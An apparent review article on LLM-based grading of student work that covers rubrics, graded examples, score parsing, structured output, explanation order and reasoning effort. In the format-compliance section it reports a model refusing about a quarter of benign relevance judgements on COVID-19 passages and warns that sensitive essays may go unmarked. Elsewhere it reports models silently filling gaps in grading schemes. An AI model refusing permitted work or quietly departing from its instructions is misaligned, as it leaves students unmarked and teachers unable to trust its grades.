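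| GPT-4o | 3.00 (+2.61) | 2.37 (+1.89) | 1.83 (+1.00) | 2.20 (+1.82) |

For every judge, the grading scheme reduced the error more than the reference solution did. However, an LLM had written each scheme from the reference solutions, so the scheme already contained the main steps of the proof. The comparison therefore doesn't fully separate the effect of knowing the proof from the effect of knowing how to award points.

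All six judges gave higher grades when the solution was added to the scheme. This reduced the average error of o3, which had been grading too low, and slightly increased that of the other five, though most of those increases are small compared with the uncertainty in the figures.

The experts had scored the proofs with the same schemes. When Ma and colleagues gave o3 a different scheme for the same problems, its accuracy fell, even when the same LLM had written both schemes from the same instructions. A teacher who wants a model to reproduce the department's marking should therefore give it the scheme the department uses, rather than ask a model to write a more detailed one.

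### What graded examples change

Poličar, Curk and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Assignment Grading with Large Language Models*, tested rubrics and graded examples separately in a bioinformatics course at the University of Ljubljana. Six models from 2024 marked written answers to 36 questions, and the researchers compared the models' marks with teaching assistants' marks on 670 answers. The prompt could include up to ten graded examples, chosen to show different combinations of met and unmet criteria.

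The models were stricter than the teaching assistants when given only the rubric and more lenient when given only the examples. Their average severity was closest to the assistants' when they had both, because the two biases offset each other. But the models judged about the same share of criteria correctly with all three prompts, so there is little sign that combining the rubric and examples helped them recognise which answers met which criteria.

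Examples alone worked adequately for simple questions but much worse for hard or open-ended ones. Poličar and colleagues suggest that answers to hard questions vary too much for a few examples to cover. The teaching assistants had also revised the rubrics after comparing GPT-4o's marks with their own on this pool of answers, so the rubric prompts may look somewhat better than they would on new work.

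Other experiments found larger benefits. When Xie and colleagues added a single graded example to their operating-systems prompt, the average error fell on all six questions and the correlation with human marks rose on five, in one case from 0.66 to 0.78. The example they print includes an explanation that the student lost two marks for finding the right address but the wrong value. Such an explanation contains part of the marking scheme, which may be why the example improved the ranking of answers as well as the severity of the marking.

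In *Automated Multiple Mini Interview (MMI) Scoring* (2026), removing three graded examples lowered QWK from 0.663 to 0.503 on one set of school essays. Graded examples also raised GPT-4's QWK in the Arabic experiment. In both cases, the examples could have changed how severely the model grades rather than helped it rank responses more accurately.

Who marked the examples also matters. *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break* used examples with marks and reasons from the study's most accurate model instead of the human graders' marks. A model that learns from such examples learns to imitate that model, including its mistakes.

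### Examples that fixed the marks but not the order

The physics study by Yeadon and colleagues shows how misleading a gain from graded examples can be. The researchers used short essays, some written by students and some by AI models, on topics such as interpretations of quantum mechanics. Each script contained five essays, and five people marked every script out of 100.

The same five models marked the essays in three conditions. In the blind condition, they had no marking guidance. In the second, they had the human markers' guidance, which listed course content and ideas that an essay might include. In the third, they had that guidance and five graded scripts, taken from the 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentiles of the human marks. Setting those five aside left 55 scripts for the comparison.

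| Marker | Average mark | Standard deviation | Average error | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 66.3 | 6.1 | 6.84 | 0.054 |
| Models, blind | 52.4 | 11.0 | 13.42 | 0.088 |
| Models, guidance | 53.6 | 9.8 | 12.86 | −0.044 |
| Models, guidance and examples | 64.0 | 4.3 | 3.16 | 0.034 |

For the humans, the last two columns compare pairs of markers. For the models, they compare the average of the five models' marks with the average of the five human marks.

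The guidance alone made little difference. The examples moved the models' marks onto the human scale and cut their average error by three-quarters, to less than half the typical gap between two human markers. But the models' ranking of the scripts was still almost unrelated to the human ranking.

The marks on the examples explain how this could happen. They were 12.2, 13.0, 13.4, 13.6 and 14.2 out of 20 per essay, or 61 to 71 out of 100 for a script. A model could learn from them that nearly every script deserves a mark in the sixties, without learning what separates a 61 from a 71. If those percentiles are typical of the other 55 scripts, giving every script 67 without reading it would produce an average error of a little over 2 marks, which is lower than that of the five models combined.

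Matching the spread of the marks would not solve the problem either. Yeadon and colleagues give the example of five essays that deserve 12, 14, 16, 18 and 20. A marker who gives those same marks in reverse order matches the average and the spread but ranks every pair of essays in the wrong order.

The models' marks followed a pattern. In repeated blind runs, DeepSeek-V3.2's rankings correlated with each other at 0.82 but with the human ranking at only 0.15, so it was ranking the scripts by something that the human markers did not reward. Authorship may partly explain this, because the models generally gave lower marks to AI-written essays than to human-written ones, while the human markers' averages for the two groups were almost identical.

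### The weakness of the human benchmark

It would be wrong to conclude from this that the models cannot judge essays, because the human markers did not agree on the order of the scripts either. The rank correlation between two of them averaged only 0.054. Averaging five markers removes some of the noise, and a standard formula (Spearman–Brown) gives a rough idea of how much. If a perfect grader ranked the scripts by exactly the quality that the markers were all trying to measure, its expected correlation with their average would be about

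$$\sqrt{\frac{5 \times 0.054}{1 + 4 \times 0.054}} \approx 0.47$$

Even a perfect grader would therefore get a mediocre result on this benchmark. The models' correlations were well below 0.47, which suggests that they did fall short. But the confidence interval for agreement between the human markers runs from −0.21 to 0.31, and if the true agreement is zero, no grader could do better than chance. The experiment shows that examples can reduce error without improving the ranking, but it leaves open whether they would improve the ranking of essays that human markers rank consistently.

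On other kinds of physics work, the same models ranked answers much as humans did. The table gives the range of rank correlations across individual models.

| Work | Material in the prompt | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| University exam questions | none | 0.61 to 0.69 |
| School and textbook questions | none | 0.72 to 0.85 |
| School and textbook questions | correct solution | 0.82 to 0.89 |
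| School and textbook questions | false solution | 0.59 to 0.74 |
| Essays | none | −0.01 to 0.15 |
| Essays | guidance | −0.10 to 0.05 |
| Essays | guidance and examples | −0.02 to 0.11 |
| Scientific plots | description of each mark | 0.84 to 0.91 |

The plots came from 100 student and AI submissions to a laboratory course. Three of the models marked them from 0 to 5, using a short description of each mark but no standard answer or graded examples. Yeadon and colleagues conclude that models mark well when a task has features a marker can check, such as a number, a derivation or a labelled axis.

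This is plausible, but the essays also differed much less in quality than the plots did. Human markers gave the AI plots an average of 40.7 out of 70 and the student plots 64.3, and work that differs so much is easy to rank. The middle 90% of the essays were within about ten marks of each other. Essays that ranged from failing to excellent might have produced better agreement among both the humans and the models.

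Yeadon and colleagues recommend checking that human markers agree on how to rank the work before using a model to mark it. A teacher can do this by having two people independently mark a few dozen scripts. If their rankings don't match, a drop in the model's average error after adding examples isn't evidence that it grades individual students more fairly.

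## Whether the model returns a usable score

Before anyone can compare a model's mark with a teacher's, a program has to find the mark in the reply. Format compliance is the share of replies in which the program can read a permitted mark in the format the prompt requested. The invented replies below use the 0–3 scale from the question about wet clothes.

| Failure | Example | Can a program recover the mark? |
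|---|---|---|
| Mark inside a sentence | The final mark is 2 out of 3. | Yes, if it picks the right number |
| Wrong scale | 70/100 | Only by guessing how the scales correspond |
| Range | 1–2 | Only with an arbitrary rule |
| Explanation with no mark | Good on the wind, but evaporation is missing. | No |
| Refusal | I can't help with this answer. | No, because the model made no judgement |
| Reply cut off by a length limit | The student earns 1 mark for the wind and | No, but it may mistake the 1 for the mark |

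### Failures in the Arabic study

Ghazawi and Simpson ran into several of these failures with GPT-4. When they asked for a mark out of 5, some replies contained marks out of 100 or unrequested feedback. When they listed the six permitted grades, GPT-4 mostly returned valid ones but still sometimes added an explanation or gave a range. Even when they asked for only a score, some replies read "The final grade is: 3 out of 5", so they extracted the grade with regular expressions, which are patterns for searching text.

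The other models received the same detailed prompt, with graded examples. Aya usually returned the score alone. AceGPT typically put it in a short sentence, which the researchers counted as following the instruction, although a stricter definition would not. Jais often ignored the instructions, though a version trained on conversations did better. Aya followed the instruction well but graded poorly, with a QWK of 0.13 on the whole dataset, compared with 0.20 for Jais and 0.55 for AceGPT.

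Ghazawi and Simpson report no compliance rates and do not explain how they handled replies without a usable mark. They may have dropped some. They report that when GPT-4 graded question 4 without seeing graded examples, 95.83% of its grades were within one mark of the lecturer's. That equals 23 out of 24, but the question's test set has 27 answers, and no whole number out of 27 gives that percentage. Three missing grades would explain the figure, but so would a different test set.

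### Malformed replies and refusals in newer models

Newer models comply much better on simple ratings, at least when they judge text that isn't student work. In JudgeSense, Bellibatlu and colleagues asked 25 LLM judges for a single label in each reply. When the judges rated summaries from 1 to 5, 20 of them never gave a malformed reply, and the other five did so at most 0.8% of the time. But a model that complies on one task can fail often on another. When the judges chose the more relevant of two passages, the two highest rates of malformed replies were 22.4%, for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and 9.2%.

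The passages were about COVID-19, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 also refused 249 of the 1,000 requests. It returned 583 verdicts and 168 malformed replies. The 22.4% is the share of malformed replies among the 751 requests it did not refuse. Counting refusals as malformed would have raised the figure to 41.7% and made the formatting problem look much larger than it was.

Bellibatlu and colleagues give several reasons for recording refusals separately. A refusal contains no judgement, so better extraction cannot recover one. Refusals are also more likely on sensitive material, and rewording a prompt can change whether the model answers. In a school, this could mean that essays about drugs or self-harm go unmarked more often than others. Companies label refusals differently, so a program that recognises only one company's label would miss refusals from the others' models.

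Bellibatlu and colleagues gave every judge the same limit of 1,024 tokens per reply. Giving reasoning models a higher limit than ordinary models would have made it impossible to tell whether differences came from the models or the limits. A tight limit can cut off a judge that writes an introduction before its verdict. The researchers did not measure how much the limit matters.

In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (Ayyagari, 2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro compared pairs of AI-written answers and gave its verdict after an explanation. About 24% of the comparisons produced no readable verdict because the reply reached the 4,096-token limit first. Explanations normally took a few hundred tokens, so Ayyagari attributes the failures to the model repeating itself, probably because the experiment allowed it very little reasoning. A higher limit alone would not stop the repetition.

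### Stricter wording and pattern matching

Stricter wording takes almost no effort to add, but the Arabic study found that it does not guarantee a usable score. Requesting a mark in a recognisable place seems to work better than forbidding all other text. In tests of LLM judges, *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (2026) found that all but the smallest models reliably included a requested JSON object, a standard format with named fields such as {"mark": 2}. Only a few consistently returned the object and nothing else.

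Pattern matching can extract a number that isn't the mark. If a program takes the last number in "The final grade is: 3 out of 5", it records a 5. Taking the first number fails when a model suggests a mark and then revises it. The program in *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026) therefore searches from the end of the reply, giving priority to answers inside a box that the prompt requested.

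Another error occurs when a program reads only the first digit of a score. The program in *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) matches whole numbers so that it does not read "10" as "1". *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) found, while preparing to score text from 0 to 100, that reading only the judge's first token would have turned an 85 into an 8. This mistake is more dangerous than an unreadable reply because it produces no error message.

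The best safeguard is to check a sample by hand. *Do LLMs Overthink Basic Math Reasoning?* (2025) checked 500 replies to maths problems this way and found that its program had extracted an answer from 98.7% of them, with a false positive rate of 0.9%. The check needs repeating for each model and task. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), pattern matching failed on 3.6% of a small Llama 3 model's replies to an easy science test and 36.4% of its replies to a hard one.

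A second model can also extract the score. The essay-scoring system in *Improve LLM-based Automatic Essay Scoring with Linguistic Features* (2025) uses one to convert replies to JSON, with an overall parsing error just under 7%. A second model handles more varied wording than a pattern can, but it may copy the wrong number.

### Asking again

If a program can't read the model's reply, it can repeat the request or send the reply back for correction, as *RPRA* (2026) does with its LLM judge. Correction is safer when the first reply contains a judgement, because the model only has to restate it. If it contains none, the student's mark will come from the correction request, a different prompt from the one used to grade everyone else.

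Neither method guarantees a usable reply, and retries help less than the failure rate suggests. If each reply had an independent 24% chance of failing, ten attempts would all fail for fewer than one comparison in a million. In Ayyagari's experiment, all ten failed for one of the first 80 comparisons. Some inputs are evidently much more likely to cause failures than others, so a grading system needs a limit on retries and a person to mark the answers that still have no usable score.

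### Structured output

Structured output prevents most format failures while the model is writing. A model writes one token at a time, and at each step it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The program sets the probability of each forbidden token to zero and divides the others by their total, so that they add up to 1 again. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, write this as

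$$P_C(s) = \frac{P(s)}{Z} \quad \text{if } s \text{ is permitted}, \qquad P_C(s) = 0 \quad \text{otherwise}$$

where $P(s)$ is the original probability of token $s$ and $Z$ is the total probability of the permitted tokens. Suppose the schema (the definition of a valid reply) permits only a whole number from 0 to 5, and the model's probabilities for its first token are as follows:

| Next token | Free decoding | Restricted decoding |
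|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| The | 0.20 | 0 |
| I | 0.10 | 0 |

If a model's output is restricted to marks, it must return one instead of starting a sentence. In Ayyagari's study, enforcing a schema cut unreadable verdicts from about 24% to almost none, and the explanation still came before the verdict.

A company's structured-output service can still fail. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (2026) compared results with and without enforcement on 115 items. With enforcement, the share of replies that passed the benchmark's JSON check rose by almost ten percentage points for two Gemini models but fell from 86.9% to 80.8% for GPT-5.4.

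A score can also be in the right format and still be a poor grade. In the same benchmark, which tests how accurately models extract information, all 21 models passed the JSON check more than 84% of the time, but none got more than 80.4% of the values right. Aya's marks would likewise pass a schema check.

Structured output can also hide a model's uncertainty. Five judges in JudgeSense sometimes answered "UNCLEAR" instead of giving a rating from 1 to 5. A schema that permits only numbers would have forced them to choose a rating. A "cannot mark" option lets the model refer the answer to a teacher.

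### Whether restricted decoding changes the marks

No published study seems to have compared grades for the same student answers with and without restricted decoding. The available evidence comes mostly from reasoning problems, where requesting a format seems to do more harm than enforcing it.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured the two effects separately. For six open-weights models, requesting a format such as JSON lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and enforcing it lowered accuracy by a further 1.6. Most of the recent closed models they tested lost little or no accuracy. One exception was GPT-5.4 nano, whose accuracy in maths fell by 59.4 points with enforced XML but rose slightly with enforced JSON.

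Nguyen and colleagues argue that earlier studies blamed restricted decoding for effects caused by differences in prompts and formats. When they kept prompts and formats the same, restricted decoding matched or outperformed free decoding on 11 open models. They also prove that restricted decoding cannot make the correct answer less likely if the schema permits that answer and the model's earlier reasoning stays the same.

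The proof offers only limited reassurance about grading. If the answer in the example deserves a 3, restriction raises the probability of the right mark from 0.40 to 0.57, but it also raises the probability of a wrong 4 from 0.30 to 0.43, so the model is no better at choosing between them. The gain comes from preventing replies in the wrong format, which count as errors in the proof. But a reply beginning with "The" might have ended with a correct mark that pattern matching could have recovered.

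Other results conflict. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites an experiment by Ray in which strict enforcement lowered accuracy by up to 8.7 points, and a causal analysis that found no effect of output format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

*The Paradox of Robustness* (2026) comes closer to grading, because it tested whether an emotional story influenced eight models' decisions to approve or deny requests. The story had almost no effect with either JSON or free text, so the models' resistance to bias didn't come from the schema. This doesn't show that individual decisions stayed the same.

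A school could test this by grading the same answers with and without schema enforcement, keeping the prompt and the order of the fields the same, and comparing the marks wherever both replies are readable. If the schema left no room for an explanation before the mark, the comparison would also measure the effect of leaving out the explanation.

### What to do with missing marks

Unusable replies bias the results when they are more common for some kinds of answer than others. Suppose human markers pass 70 of 100 answers and fail 30. The model returns usable marks for 90 of the 100, passing 64 of the 68 that the humans passed and 6 of the 22 that they failed. Its other 10 replies are unusable, and 8 of those are for answers that the humans failed. When asked again about these 10 answers, the model returns a usable mark for each, passing both of the answers that the humans passed and 4 of the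 8 that they failed.

| Result | Drop them | Count them as zero | Ask again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers included | 90 | 100 | 100 |
| Model's pass rate | 77.8% | 70% | 76% |
| Agreement with humans on pass or fail | 88.9% | 88% | 86% |
| Failing answers that the model passed | 27% | 20% | 33% |

Dropping the unusable replies gives the highest agreement because it leaves out answers that are hard for the model. It also changes the group, raising the human pass rate from 70% for all 100 answers to 75.6% for the remaining 90. Counting the replies as zero matches the human pass rate exactly, but only by luck. Eight answers the model never marked count as correct fails, while two students who deserved to pass receive zeros because of a formatting error. Asking again gives the lowest agreement in this example, but only this option measures how the model marks all 100 answers.

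The choice between counting unusable replies as zero and leaving them out can matter far more when there are many of them. In *Cognition-Oriented Emotion Tracing from Causes to Consequences in Real-World Social Scenes* (2026), only 17% of one model's replies on one task were readable. Its average score was 4.64 with unreadable replies counted as zero and 27.38 with them left out. Even a low failure rate can change a close ranking. Patel, Rezende and McClain (2026), in *GIM*, found that a failure rate of 2.3% pushed GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting below the next-highest setting in average score.

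Those models were taking a test, so there is a case for giving them zero when they fail to answer. When a model is grading, a zero would penalize a student who did nothing wrong, so a reply that is still unusable after a fixed number of retries should go to a human marker.

A study of a grader's accuracy should report how many replies were unusable and how many were refusals, and show results under more than one way of handling them. *When Synthetic Users Fail*, for instance, gives results with invalid replies left out and with each counted as a failure. In the example above, the model agreed with the humans on 80 of its 90 usable marks, so agreement over all 100 answers would be between 80% and 90%, depending on how it would have marked the other ten.

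## Whether asking for only a score changes the score

Asking for only a score can change the score, but experiments have not shown that scores given with an explanation are generally more accurate. Many current models reason before they reply, so the instruction keeps the explanation out of the reply but does not stop the reasoning.

### Four ways to get a mark

Each token a model writes depends only on the prompt and the tokens before it, so an explanation can affect the score only if it comes first.

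| Condition | What the model writes | What the mark can depend on |
|---|---|---|
| Score only | 2 | The prompt |
| Score, then explanation | 2. Right about the wind, but evaporation is missing. | The prompt |
| Explanation, then score | Right about the wind, but evaporation is missing. 2 | The prompt and the explanation |
| Score only, after reasoning | Reasoning that the teacher may not see, then 2 | The prompt and the reasoning |

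When the explanation comes first, the probability of a mark $m$ for a prompt $x$ is a weighted average over all the explanations $e$ that the model might write:

$$P(m \mid x) = \sum_e P(e \mid x)\,P(m \mid x, e)$$

The model writes only one of these explanations in each reply, and the mark depends partly on which one. This can help, because a model that has noted a missing point is more likely to deduct a mark for it. But if the explanation overlooks something the student wrote, the mark may repeat the mistake, as in the AutoSCORE example, where the first call recorded only one of the student's two proposed improvements.

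The first two conditions should give nearly the same marks. Any difference beyond random variation comes from the wording, since only one of the prompts mentions an explanation.

In the last condition, the instruction "return only the final mark" removes the explanation from the reply, but the model still reasons. A reasoning model that returns only a number is therefore closer to the third condition than to the first, except that the teacher may have no explanation to read.

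### Evidence from LLM judges

*LLM as a Scorer* (Chen, Chu and Nakayama, 2024) was an early test of whether the order of the score and the reasons affects the score. Four versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 rated 25 sets of AI-written dialogues, each with at least one flaw such as repetition or contradiction. The scale ran from 1 (no issues) to 10 (severe problems), so a higher score is a harsher one. Some prompts described the output format, while others gave an example of it.

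| Model version | Format request | Score only | Score first | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, June 2023 | Description | 4.03 | 4.66 | 5.78 |
| GPT-3.5, November 2023 | Example | 4.51 | 5.49 | 7.66 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 | Description | 3.13 | 3.26 | 5.34 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Description | 6.74 | 7.69 | 7.54 |
| GPT-4, November 2023 | Example | 8.18 | 7.55 | 7.39 |

The June version of GPT-4 behaved as the mechanism predicts. Adding an explanation after the score barely changed its average, but putting the reasons first raised it by about two points. The November version instead gave slightly lower scores with reasons first than with the score first. The wording of the request affected its scores more than the order did, as its score-only average differed by 1.44 points between the two ways of requesting the format.

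The prompts also told the models to weigh the number of issues more than their impact. When Chen and colleagues removed this rule and their other special rules for one set of dialogues, most scores fell and the conditions differed less. Listing the issues first probably makes it easier for a model to follow a rule about counting them. If so, the order of the issues and the score should matter most for marking schemes that count points.

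The study had no human ratings, so there is no way to tell whether 3.26 or 5.34 was closer to the right score. A score of 1 would have been wrong, because every set of dialogues had a flaw.

Fu and Liu tested explanations with GPT-4o, which scored answers to reading questions from 1 to 5 in 11 languages. They used a general rubric that described the scale briefly and a specific one that gave detailed rules for each score.

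| Rubric | Output | Average score | Kappa across languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Score only | 4.66 | 0.252 |
| General | Score and explanation | 4.57 | 0.321 |
| Specific | Score only | 4.63 | 0.215 |
| Specific | Score and explanation | 4.67 | 0.224 |

On translations, explanations raised kappa by 0.015 with the general rubric and 0.005 with the specific one. Fu and Liu conclude that explanations make judgements more consistent across languages, but only one of the four gains is larger than 0.02.

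The experiment's output template puts the explanation before the grade, so it compares score-only replies with explanation-first replies. This cannot show whether the gain came from writing the explanation first or from being asked for one at all. A condition that asked for the score first and the explanation second would have separated these two possibilities.

Even the largest gain in kappa may not reflect better judgement. Every answer deserved a 5, yet with the general rubric the average score fell from 4.66 to 4.57 when GPT-4o explained its scores. Fewer 5s reduce the agreement expected by chance, which can raise kappa even if the model gives the same score in different languages no more often than before.

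Mehrabi and colleagues also found that scores varied less across languages when judges wrote an assessment before scoring. Their chain-of-thought prompt asked for a step-by-step assessment and then a score, while their plain prompt asked for a score and then a brief justification. The coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the languages' average scores divided by their mean, was 0.036 for the chain-of-thought prompt and 0.135 for the plain prompt.

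That comparison is unfair to the plain prompt, because the researchers did not use chain-of-thought on translations, where scores varied most between languages. On summaries alone, the figures were 0.021 and 0.031. In mathematics, chain-of-thought gave English solutions 0.54 points more on average than solutions in languages with little training data. This was the largest gap in favour of English of any strategy, but it is based on only eight problems per language.

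The steadiest prompt also did not consistently agree best with human ratings. The prompt that described the judge as a professional had the highest average correlation with them, 0.483. Chain-of-thought was presumably compared with human ratings only on English summaries, since the other two sets of ratings were for translations. Its steadiness across languages is therefore weak evidence that it grades more accurately in any of them.

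### Evidence from student work

The most direct test on student essays found that the effect of the order of score and comment depends on the model. *LLMs can Perform Multi-Dimensional Analytic Writing Assessments* (Wang, Makarova and colleagues, 2025) used 141 literature reviews by graduate students writing in English as a second language. The models scored each review on nine criteria on a 10-point scale, normally giving the score before the comment. The researchers then changed one thing at a time and measured the agreement (QWK) between the original and new scores.

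| Change | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Comment before score | 0.75 | 0.51 |
| Less background in the instructions | 0.78 | 0.66 |
| References removed from the essay | 0.69 | 0.71 |
| Temperature raised from 0 to 1, two runs | 0.73 and 0.79 | not tested |

Putting the comment first changed GPT-4o's scores about as much as raising the temperature, which makes a model choose its tokens more randomly, so it had no clear effect beyond ordinary variation. Llama's scores changed more with this edit than with either of the others, although 81% of them stayed within one mark of the original. These figures measure how much the scores changed, but not whether they moved closer to the human scores.

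Score-only marking can be accurate even without hidden reasoning. In *LLM Performance on a Real, Double-Marked GCSE Benchmark*, Fox, Samra and Jung (2026) tested models on 32,534 answers to mock GCSEs, the exams that students in England, Wales and Northern Ireland take at about 16. Two examiners had marked each answer. The models returned only a number, with reasoning switched off for all but Gemini 3.1 Pro, which ran at its lowest reasoning setting.

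| Subject | Best model | QWK between model and examiners | QWK between examiners |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | GPT-5.5 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Mathematics | Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.86 | 0.84 |
| Science | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.74 | 0.69 |

The examiners' own errors limit how much an explanation could improve these results. The English examiners have a QWK of only 0.65 with each other. If each examiner's mark is the true mark plus an independent error, a grader that always gave the true mark would have a QWK of about 0.8 with each of them. GPT-5.5 is already close to that limit.

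The English result rests on only eight questions, and the researchers work for Medly AI, which wrote the mock exams. They never asked for explanations, so they cannot say whether doing so would have improved the marking. But the results are strong evidence that a grader can mark school exams well without writing out its reasons.

A model trained to grade can benefit from explanations even when they come after the score. *Teach-to-Reason with Scoring* (Do, Ryu and Lee, 2025) trained a small model on school essays to give a score followed by a reason. The model agreed with human markers more closely than the same model trained on scores alone, and putting the score first worked better than putting it last. Because an explanation cannot influence a score that precedes it in a reply, the benefit must come from training, where learning to predict the reasons changed the model. A teacher who only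 writes a prompt should not expect the same gain.

### Score-only replies from reasoning models

*The Impact of LLM Self-Consistency and Reasoning Effort on Automated Scoring Accuracy* (Frohn, 2026) varied how much models reasoned before marking. The study used 900 conversations in which an AI assistant asked high-school students to explain their answers to mathematics questions. The models decided whether the student had met each criterion in the rubric. The table shows their agreement with the majority verdict of three human raters, measured by Cohen's kappa.

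| Reasoning | GPT-5.4 Nano | GPT-5.4 Mini | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3 Flash | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None or minimal | 0.750 | 0.756 | 0.701 | 0.713 | not available |
| Low | 0.700 | 0.705 | 0.760 | 0.710 | 0.794 |
| Medium | 0.743 | 0.752 | 0.759 | 0.782 | 0.788 |
| High | 0.742 | 0.763 | 0.763 | 0.771 | 0.793 |

More reasoning improved accuracy overall, but not for every model. GPT-5.4 improved as soon as it reasoned, while the two smaller GPT models did worse at the low reasoning setting and then only returned to their original accuracy with more reasoning. Gemini 3 Flash did not improve at its low setting, probably because it didn't reason there. It produced no reasoning tokens in a sample of 20 calls.

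Every prompt in this study asked for a reason of up to 25 words before the verdict, so the gains for GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash were over replies that already included a short explanation. Hidden reasoning might help more when the reply contains only a score, but the experiment did not test that.

Earlier reasoning models did not grade especially well. Frohn cites a second 2025 study by Yoshida, in which o3-mini and o4-mini agreed with expert scores on TOEFL essays less closely than GPT-4o mini, which doesn't reason first. In *Comparison of Scoring Rationales Between Large Language Models and Human Raters* (Hua, Jiao and Song, 2025), seven models marked 30 emails written in Chinese by US college students. The reasoning model o1 reached a QWK of 0.66 and 0.58 with the two human raters, compared with 0.86 and 0.90 for GPT-4o. Both studies compare different models, so something other than reasoning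 may explain the gaps.

Switching reasoning on and off within one model is a cleaner test. *One Scale, Four Texts* (2026) did this with published medical grading schemes that contain gaps and overlaps. It counted how often models silently repaired a scheme by giving a grade that the text does not support. When told to apply the text literally, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next made these repairs less often with reasoning on than off for 23 of 40 items, and more often for only one.

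Reasoning did not always lead to the right answer. The English scheme assigns no grade to one sign of eye disease, so the correct reply was "none", but Qwen gave R1 without reasoning and R0 with it. A teacher's marking scheme can have similar gaps, and a score-only reply doesn't show when the model has filled one in.

### Averaging over the possible marks

A score-only reply normally contains just the mark the model chose, but the model also assigned a probability to every other mark. If the provider reveals these probabilities, a program can calculate the average mark:

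$$\bar{m} = \sum_m m\,P(m)$$

In the earlier example of restricted decoding, the model gave a probability of 0.57 to a 3 and 0.43 to a 4, for an average of 3.43. An answer with a probability of 0.95 for a 3 and 0.05 for a 4 would average 3.05. Both answers would normally receive a 3, so reporting only the single mark would lose this difference.

This method suits replies that begin with the mark. If a model first writes an explanation that ends "so the answer earns 3", the probability of a 3 will be close to 1, and the average will show little about how close the decision was. Recovering that information would require sampling many explanations and averaging their marks, which takes more computation.

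Frohn's results suggest that such sampling may not help much. Taking the majority verdict of up to seven replies raised kappa by at most 0.02 over a single reply, because each model nearly always repeated its verdict. A majority vote ignores how close the vote was, so averaging might do slightly better on a longer scale. But neither method can correct a model that gives the same wrong grade nearly every time. Corsi and colleagues found that a weighted average of three different models' marks did not consistently improve accuracy on undergraduate assignments either.

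### The choice of scale

The output request also sets the scale, which can affect agreement with humans. Li and colleagues had 12 graduate students and six LLMs rate 150 items, none of them student work, on three scales. The LLMs returned a single number with reasoning switched off. Agreement between the average human and average LLM scores (intraclass correlation) was 0.853 on a 0–5 scale, 0.805 on 0–10 and 0.840 on 0–100.

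The dip at 0–10 may come more from the humans than from the models. The LLM judges agreed with each other most closely on that scale, at 0.950, while agreement among the six male raters fell from 0.904 on the 0–5 scale to 0.836. The best scale also varied by task. It was 0–100 for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing and 0–10 for open-ended answers. A 0–5 scale is a reasonable default, but these differences are too small and too variable to justify replacing a scale that a school's markers already know.

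### Whether to ask for an explanation

Asking for only a score saves little money if the explanations it removes are short. In Frohn's study, 1,000 calls to GPT-5.4 without hidden reasoning cost $3.22, of which the prompts accounted for about $2.58, so removing the short explanations would have saved at most a fifth. Setting reasoning to high raised the cost to $6.12. Long comments are also expensive. When Wang and colleagues asked about each criterion separately, GPT-4o's comments averaged 381 tokens. At GPT-5.4's prices, a comment of that length would cost more than a prompt in Frohn's study.

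A program can read a score as easily from a reply that includes an explanation as from a score-only reply, provided the score is in a separate field.

A better argument is that a fluent explanation can make a wrong mark look right. To create training material, Do and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 70B the human marks for each essay and prompted it to justify them. For an essay about patience that had received 2 out of 6 for organisation, it wrote that the essay lacked a clear and logical structure. Do and colleagues found that LLMs were better at explaining marks they were given than at assigning marks. Such a model could presumably produce an equally fluent justification for a wrong mark.

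An explanation that resembles a human marker's doesn't reliably indicate a correct mark either. Hua and colleagues measured how similar each model's reasons were to those of one human rater. For six of the seven models, average similarity was higher when the marks differed by one point than when they matched, though for one of the six this rests on a single email. For GPT-4o, the figures were almost identical, at 0.457 for marks one point apart and 0.452 for matching marks. These results contradict the paper's statement that the reasons were consistently more similar when the marks matched.

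Models listed more problems in essays to which they gave lower scores, which Wang and colleagues find somewhat reassuring. But the models gave each score before commenting, so the same pattern would appear if a model chose a score for poor reasons and then found enough problems to justify it.

Score-only replies leave no audit trail. If a student gets 2 out of 3 with no explanation, neither the student nor the teacher can tell whether the model missed a point in the answer, misread the rubric or applied a rule that isn't in it. Do and colleagues argue that this lack of explanation leaves teachers and students unconvinced by automated marks.

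An explanation can be useful in an appeal even if it doesn't reveal how the model chose the mark. If the model writes that an answer never mentions evaporation, the student can point to the sentence that does. Explanations can also directly expose errors that a score alone would hide. In the Korean experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that a counsellor had summarised the conversation, then wrongly recorded a violation for not summarising.

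When students can challenge their marks, it therefore makes sense to ask for a short explanation before the score and to store that explanation. If a school collects only scores and asks for an explanation when a student appeals, the model will be justifying a mark it has already been shown. Having a teacher mark the answer again without seeing the first mark would be fairer.

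## How to test whether a grade depends on the prompt

A test of prompt sensitivity has to start by measuring how often the model's grade for the same answer changes when the prompt stays the same. Suppose a model gives a student's answer a 2, then a 3 after someone translates the instructions. It might also have given a 3 on a second run with the original prompt, so the translation may not have caused the change.

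### Separating wording from noise

Bellibatlu and colleagues designed JudgeSense to test whether an LLM's grade depends on the prompt. They tested 25 LLM judges on 880 items from datasets that people had already labelled. None of the items were student work. The task closest to grading was rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. In the other tasks, the judges decided whether a statement was true, which of two passages was more relevant to a query, and which of two responses was better.

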